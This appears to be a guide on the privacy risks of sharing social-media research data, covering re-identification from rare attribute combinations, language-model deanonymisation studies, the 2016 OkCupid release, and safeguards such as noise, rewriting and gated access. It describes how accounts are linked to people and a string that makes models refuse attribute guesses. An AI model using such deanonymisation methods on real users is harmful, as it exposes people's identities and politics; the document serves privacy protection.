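A file with no text can still identify people. Suppose a researcher releases one row for each of the 6,118 users whose declared party Cinus and colleagues collected, giving the user's party, gender and birth year. Two parties, two genders and 50 birth years make 200 combinations, with an average of about 31 people in each. But Reddit's users are mostly young, so the file might contain only one Republican woman born in 1950, or none.

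Some users become far easier to identify if one more column records who has commented in a small forum for fountain-pen collectors. Suppose 31 of the 6,118 users have. If they fall at random across the 200 cells, about 27 of them will be the only collector in their cell. About 23 will be the only collector of their gender and birth year, so someone who knows those two facts can find out their party. For example, a man who knows that a female colleague collects fountain pens and was born in 1979 can look for the one matching row and read her party from it.

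Someone who thinks he has found a colleague's row in the file could be wrong. If five women born in 1979 comment in the forum and only one of them is in the file, the row may well belong to someone else. He may not realize this, in which case he will attribute a stranger's party to his colleague and she will have to deal with the consequences.

### Linking accounts with language models

Until recently, linking a pseudonymous account to a person required structured data or hours of an investigator's time. That difficulty protected pseudonymous users, but Lermen and colleagues reported in February 2026 that language models have removed much of the protection.

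The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. For one test, they used people who had linked their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn profile, removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, and measured how often their system restored the connection. For two other tests, they split each Reddit user's history into two parts and treated the parts as separate accounts. Recall and precision here refer to matches between accounts rather than labels.

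| What the system had to match | Accounts | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile with a Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45% |
| A Reddit user's earlier comments with later ones, after a gap of a year | 5,000 | 10,000 | about 33% |
| A Reddit user's comments in r/movies with those in smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 3% |

An older method that compares structured data, such as film ratings, identified almost nobody at this precision. People who had written more were much easier to identify. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A dataset with people's whole histories is therefore much riskier than one with a single post from each person.

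Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. In one test, agents with web access proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of the names correct, although they could not be certain.

The recall figures probably overstate the danger to a careful user. People who link their account to LinkedIn are not hiding their identity, and two parts of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. Every account in the table's tests also had a correct match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system would still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision. They also argue that the low rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts even if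 the recall does not. For a file of 6,118 people, the 3% recall in the hardest test would mean about 170 correct identifications.

### The OkCupid release

In May 2016 two Danish students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær, published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. They had collected it with a scraper, a program that saves web pages automatically, and posted it on the Open Science Framework, where researchers share their work. *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (Hackett, 2016) reported that the data included usernames, political leanings, drug use and intimate sexual details. According to Motherboard, it also included ages, genders, locations and answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions.

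The researchers who posted personal information from 70,000 OkCupid profiles had not asked the users for consent. HotHardware's *Big Data Researchers Post Personal Info Of 70,000 OkCupid Profiles* quotes their defence that the data "are or were already publicly available" and that the release "merely presents it [in] a more useful form".

The first claim was doubtful. The information was available to users who had signed in, according to Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published*. OkCupid let people hide their profiles from anyone who wasn't signed in, so the file probably included some that their owners had kept off the open web. The second claim was true, but the more useful form was also more dangerous, because anyone with the file could sort 70,000 people by their sexual preferences instead of browsing individual profiles as a member of the site could. Zimmer (2018),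 in *New article*, answers the students' defence by applying contextual integrity, under which data visible in one setting isn't automatically free to use in another.

The usernames made identification easier because people often use the same one on several sites. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed in a tweet that he could link the sexual preferences and histories of over 10,000 of the users to their real names with 90% accuracy.

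The Open Science Framework removed the file after OkCupid filed a copyright claim, according to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016). The file had been online for only a few days, but Markham's *OKCupid data release fiasco* reports that many people had already downloaded it and were sharing it in other forms. Denmark's data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative and asked one of the students how they had collected, stored and released the data. Kirkegaard had submitted the accompanying paper to a journal he edited himself, so the project lacked the usual check by an independent editor.

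A release like this can make later research easier to approve. Metcalf (2017) points out that US research rules exempt projects that use existing public datasets, on the assumption that they pose minimal risk. The assumption is mistaken, because combining a public dataset with others can cause serious harm. Someone who downloaded the OkCupid file could have argued that research using it needed no review because the dataset was now public.

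### Comparing the safeguards

Researchers can combine several safeguards, and each has a different weakness.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it costs | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group totals only | Reading a label from one person's row | Others can't run new analyses | Small groups, and changes between versions |
| Suppressing small cells | Singling out members of rare groups | Rare groups vanish from the results | Numbers that readers can calculate from the rest |
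| Added noise | Working out one person's data by comparing tables | Accuracy, especially for small groups | Facts that are true of nearly everyone in a group |
| Post identifiers instead of text | Passing on posts that users have deleted | Later researchers get an incomplete copy | The account behind every post that is still online |
| Gated access with a use agreement | Casual downloads and openly improper uses | Delay, and staff to check applications | Whatever a recipient copies, loses or hands over |
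| Separate storage of labels | Exposure through the theft of one file | Extra administration | Everything, if someone gets all the files |
| Honouring deletions | Keeping people who have asked to leave | Results that others can't reproduce exactly | Old copies and trained models |
| Synthetic data | Exposing real users | It can't answer questions about real users | Real details that the generator copied |
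| Rewriting text | Some inferences from the posts | Detail and style | Clues that the rewriting missed |

### Totals, small cells and noise

Totals are the safest form of release, but a reader can still expose someone by comparing them. Suppose a forum's table lists 40 users, including 25 Democrats, and the next version lists 39 users, including 24 Democrats. If the only change was that one person withdrew, that person was a Democrat.

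Suppressing small cells means withholding any number below a threshold, such as ten. The researcher also has to check that readers can't work out the missing number. If a table with two parties gives 42 women, including 38 Democrats, and withholds the number of Republican women, a reader can subtract and get four. A cell above the threshold can still reveal personal information. If all 12 women in a forum who were born in the 1970s are Democrats, the table reveals each woman's party.

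Wider categories often help more than suppression. Replacing the 50 birth years with five ten-year bands cuts the 200 cells in the earlier example to 20, with an average of about 306 people each.

Adding noise means changing each total by a random amount. Differential privacy is a standard for deciding how much noise to add. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the researcher chooses ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the results reveal very little about whether a particular person is in the data. For a table in which each person appears in one cell, a common method then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people. That hardly matters for a total of 6,118, but it would make cells of 31 people almost useless. If ε is 1, the standard deviation falls to 1.4,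 but the factor rises to 2.7. Each further table about the same people weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up.

Adding noise to a table also doesn't protect people whose comments are in the same release. Lermen and colleagues warn that differential privacy and k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share each combination of attributes, don't account for systems that identify people from ordinary text.

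In *Twitter-Demographer*, Bianchi, Cutrona and Hovy (2022) describe a labelling tool that protects individual records in another way. It drops most identifiers, replaces usernames with codes and swaps some users' complete sets of labels, so nobody can be sure that a given row has the right labels. Bianchi and colleagues write that swapping doesn't affect analyses based on totals, which stay the same. But it weakens comparisons between labels and behaviour. If the tool shuffled the labels of a random fifth of users, a 10-point difference between women and men in how often moderators delete their comments would shrink to about 8 points.

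The tool calculates each code from the username in a way that nobody can directly reverse. But the same username always produces the same code, so someone who knows the method could calculate the codes for a list of usernames and look for matches in the dataset. Random numbers avoid this problem, provided the researcher guards or destroys the list that links them to the usernames.

### Sharing individual records

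Researchers commonly share Twitter data as post identifiers, which others use to download the posts that are still online. This excludes deleted posts, but each identifier also leads to a post's author, so a file that pairs identifiers with party labels is in effect a list of labelled accounts. Sharing only identifiers can also make results hard to reproduce. In the advice forums Reagle examined, a later team might recover only about half of the submissions.

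Researchers who share posts in other ways have to check for deletions themselves, before each release and at regular intervals afterwards. They should also take down the old version each time, because anyone who has both versions can compare them to identify the people who deleted posts.

Gated access requires researchers to apply for the data and accept conditions. Khan and colleagues used PANDORA, the dataset of real Reddit histories, under such terms. They published only aggregate results and did not redistribute comments, user identifiers or records of individual users. An agreement lets the data's owner hold recipients responsible, but it can't retrieve a leaked file or stop a court from ordering a recipient to hand it over. In a stricter version, the data stay on the owner's server, where approved researchers run their analyses and take away only totals that someone has checked. Reddit's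 and X's limits on redistribution apply in either case.

Separate storage protects mainly against theft and accidents. The team keeps the labels in one place under random numbers, the posts in another, and the key that connects them in a third. A thief who gets only the labels learns little, as long as the combinations of labels are not too rare. Once the team no longer needs to connect the files, it should destroy the key.

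Synthetic datasets such as SynthPAI, whose users are invented, let people test software without exposing anyone. But researchers can't use them to find out whether a real forum's moderators are biased. A researcher who generates artificial people from real records also has to check that the generator hasn't copied any of those records.

### Rewriting posts to hide clues

A researcher who has to share text can first ask a language model to rewrite it so that the writers' attributes are harder to guess. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tested a method that repeatedly finds the words and reasoning a model relies on when it guesses an attribute, then edits those parts of the text. When GPT-4o rewrote text from SynthPAI this way, its accuracy at guessing the writers' attributes fell from 71% to 34%, and that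 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68% to 35%. With an earlier rewriting method by Staab and colleagues, accuracy fell to 42% for GPT-4o and 44% for Gemini.

Some attributes were much easier to hide than others. These are the results for Llama 2, an older open model from Meta:

| Attribute | Correct guesses from the original text | Correct guesses after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 74% | 7% |
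| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |

Yan and colleagues note that rewriting can't fully protect attributes with few possible values, such as gender and income. A model can still guess some of these correctly without any evidence. The 53% accuracy for gender is about what random guessing would achieve if half the writers were women, so the rewriting may have removed nearly all the evidence. The rewriting failed more clearly for income, where accuracy fell by only 10 points.

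Rewriting a text to hide the writer's gender is pointless if the dataset has a column for gender. Rewriting is useful mainly for hiding other details that could help identify the writer, such as where they live and work, and the method hid these details best. But these results measure how well a model guesses attributes, not whether it can identify the writer. Lermen and colleagues caution that even good rewriting leaves clues in the meaning of a text.

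The rewritten posts were also somewhat less useful. A language model scored them on whether they kept the original meaning, read well and avoided invented details. Compared with the earlier method, the extra protection lowered the score from 88% to 87% with GPT-4o and from 92% to 81% with the older GPT-3.5. These scores may not reflect losses that matter to a particular study. For example, a linguist comparing how women and men write would receive posts from which a model had removed many of the differences.

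Yan and colleagues also tried adding a short string to otherwise unchanged posts that causes a model to refuse to guess. Accuracy fell below 7% on four open models, and the posts kept nearly all of their meaning. The method is better suited to people protecting their own posts than to a dataset, because anyone who receives the dataset can delete the string. Finding a string that works requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues have no results for this method on GPT-4o or Gemini.

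Deleting the most revealing posts is simpler but works less well. When Khan and colleagues tested deletion on SynthPAI, their system still got 66% of the labels right.

All the models in these tests are older than the best ones available in late 2026. Newer models may be able to infer traits from posts that GPT-4o could not, and a researcher can't rewrite the copies of a dataset that other people already hold.

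### Whether releasing a classifier is safer

A researcher who decides not to publish labels might publish the trained classifier instead, as Cinus and colleagues did with their code and model weights. Others can then check the work and apply the classifier to their own data without the researcher releasing anyone's party label.

A classifier can expose far more people than the 6,118 party labels it was trained on, because it can label any account with enough public comments, including those of people who never mentioned a party. Language models weaken the case for keeping the classifier private, since anyone can already ask one to guess a user's party. But running a language model on a whole site costs much more than running Naive Bayes, which can label millions of accounts almost for free. Releasing a Naive Bayes classifier therefore still helps someone who wants a very long list of users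 and their likely parties.

The weights can also reveal information about people in the training data, because they depend on how many comments each group posted in each community. The 6,118 users with a declared party had been active in 9,137 communities, so some weights probably depend on very few people. If only one of these users, a Republican, ever commented in the fountain-pen forum, the weights for that forum will point towards Republicans. Someone who knows which member was in the training data can then work out that member's party, even if the member has since deleted the comment that declared it. The researcher can prevent much of this by dropping communities with fewer than, say, 20 labelled users before training.

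Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and processed data. They think a moderately skilled person could already carry out attacks like theirs, but argued that publishing the code would make such attacks trivial. Bianchi and colleagues released their labelling tool as open-source software with privacy measures built in, but anyone who downloads it can remove them.

A compromise is to keep the classifier on a server that accepts lists of at least 500 accounts and returns only a group estimate, such as the share of women. The server should add noise to its results. Otherwise, someone could submit 500 accounts, replace one of them, submit the list again and use the difference between the results to learn how the classifier scored those two people.

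Releasing a classifier instead of the labelled data is safer for the people in the dataset but can be worse for everyone else on the site. A use agreement may be enough protection if the classifier predicts gender or broad age bands. If it predicts party, the researcher should publish the method and test results but keep the weights private, because someone could use them to list the politics of millions of people, which could do much more harm.

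### A model data statement

A data statement is a short document that accompanies a dataset and explains whom it covers, where the labels came from and what recipients may do with them. The following example describes an invented study of moderation in an American news forum.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To test whether moderators remove comments by some groups more often than others. Recipients may not use the data to label or contact individuals, or for advertising, hiring, policing or immigration decisions. |
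| People | 2,000 adult members who answered a survey in March 2026, out of 8,000 whom the team invited. People who had already left the forum are missing. |
| Consent | Every participant agreed to let the team link their answers to their public comments and share the resulting records with approved researchers. An ethics committee approved the study. |
| Gender | Participants described their gender in their own words. The team grouped the answers as woman (820), man (1,110), non-binary (30) and not stated (40). |
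| Party | The party that participants said they felt closest to in March 2026: Democratic (900), Republican (420), independent (480), other or none (200). The team inferred no one's party. |
| Age | Four bands: 18–29, 30–44, 45–59, and 60 or over. 1,850 participants stated their age. A language model inferred the band of the other 150, who had agreed to this, and a separate column marks these labels as inferred. |
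| Errors | Among participants who stated their age, the model chose the right band for 66%. It was right for 71% of those aged 18–29 but only 38% of those aged 60 or over. The appendix gives the model's version, the date and the full prompt. |
| Contents | For each person, the three labels, a broad range for the number of comments, and whether moderators removed any. The file has no text, usernames, post identifiers or dates. |
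| Public version | Totals only. The team withholds numbers below ten, and any others that would let readers calculate them. |
| Restricted version | Approved researchers can analyse the records on the team's server until June 2029. They may take away only totals that the team has checked. |
| Withdrawal | Participants can withdraw by email. The team deletes their record within 30 days and waits to update the public totals until at least ten people have withdrawn. |
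| Known risks | 14 people have a combination of age band, gender and party that nobody else in the file shares. An outside tester tried to identify 50 participants who had volunteered for the test and found none. |
| End date | The team destroys the key linking records to accounts in June 2027, after which participants can no longer withdraw. It deletes the records in June 2029. |

### Questions for a reviewer

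A reviewer may be a member of an ethics committee, a journal's referee or the archive that would host the file. These questions should expose most of the weaknesses in a plan for release:

1. What could other researchers learn from individual records that they couldn't learn from totals? If the team can't give an example, it should publish totals.

2. How many people share the rarest combination of all the columns? Checking one column at a time would have missed the fountain-pen collectors.

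3. Can anyone get from a row back to an account? The reviewer should look for text, post identifiers, exact times, unusual counts and codes calculated from usernames.

4. Who has tried to identify people in the file, and how hard? Finding none of 50 volunteers is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%, which would be 120 of the 2,000 people in the model statement.

5. Did the users agree to sharing, or only to the original study? Someone who accepted one team's research may not want a party label to reach others.

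6. What happens to existing copies when someone withdraws? A promise to delete the team's own copy isn't enough if recipients keep theirs.

7. Who could force the team or a recipient to hand over the records? If a government that might punish the users could do so, the team should not keep their party labels.

8. Could the team begin with a more restricted release? It can widen access later if the safeguards hold, but it can't take back a file that people have already downloaded.
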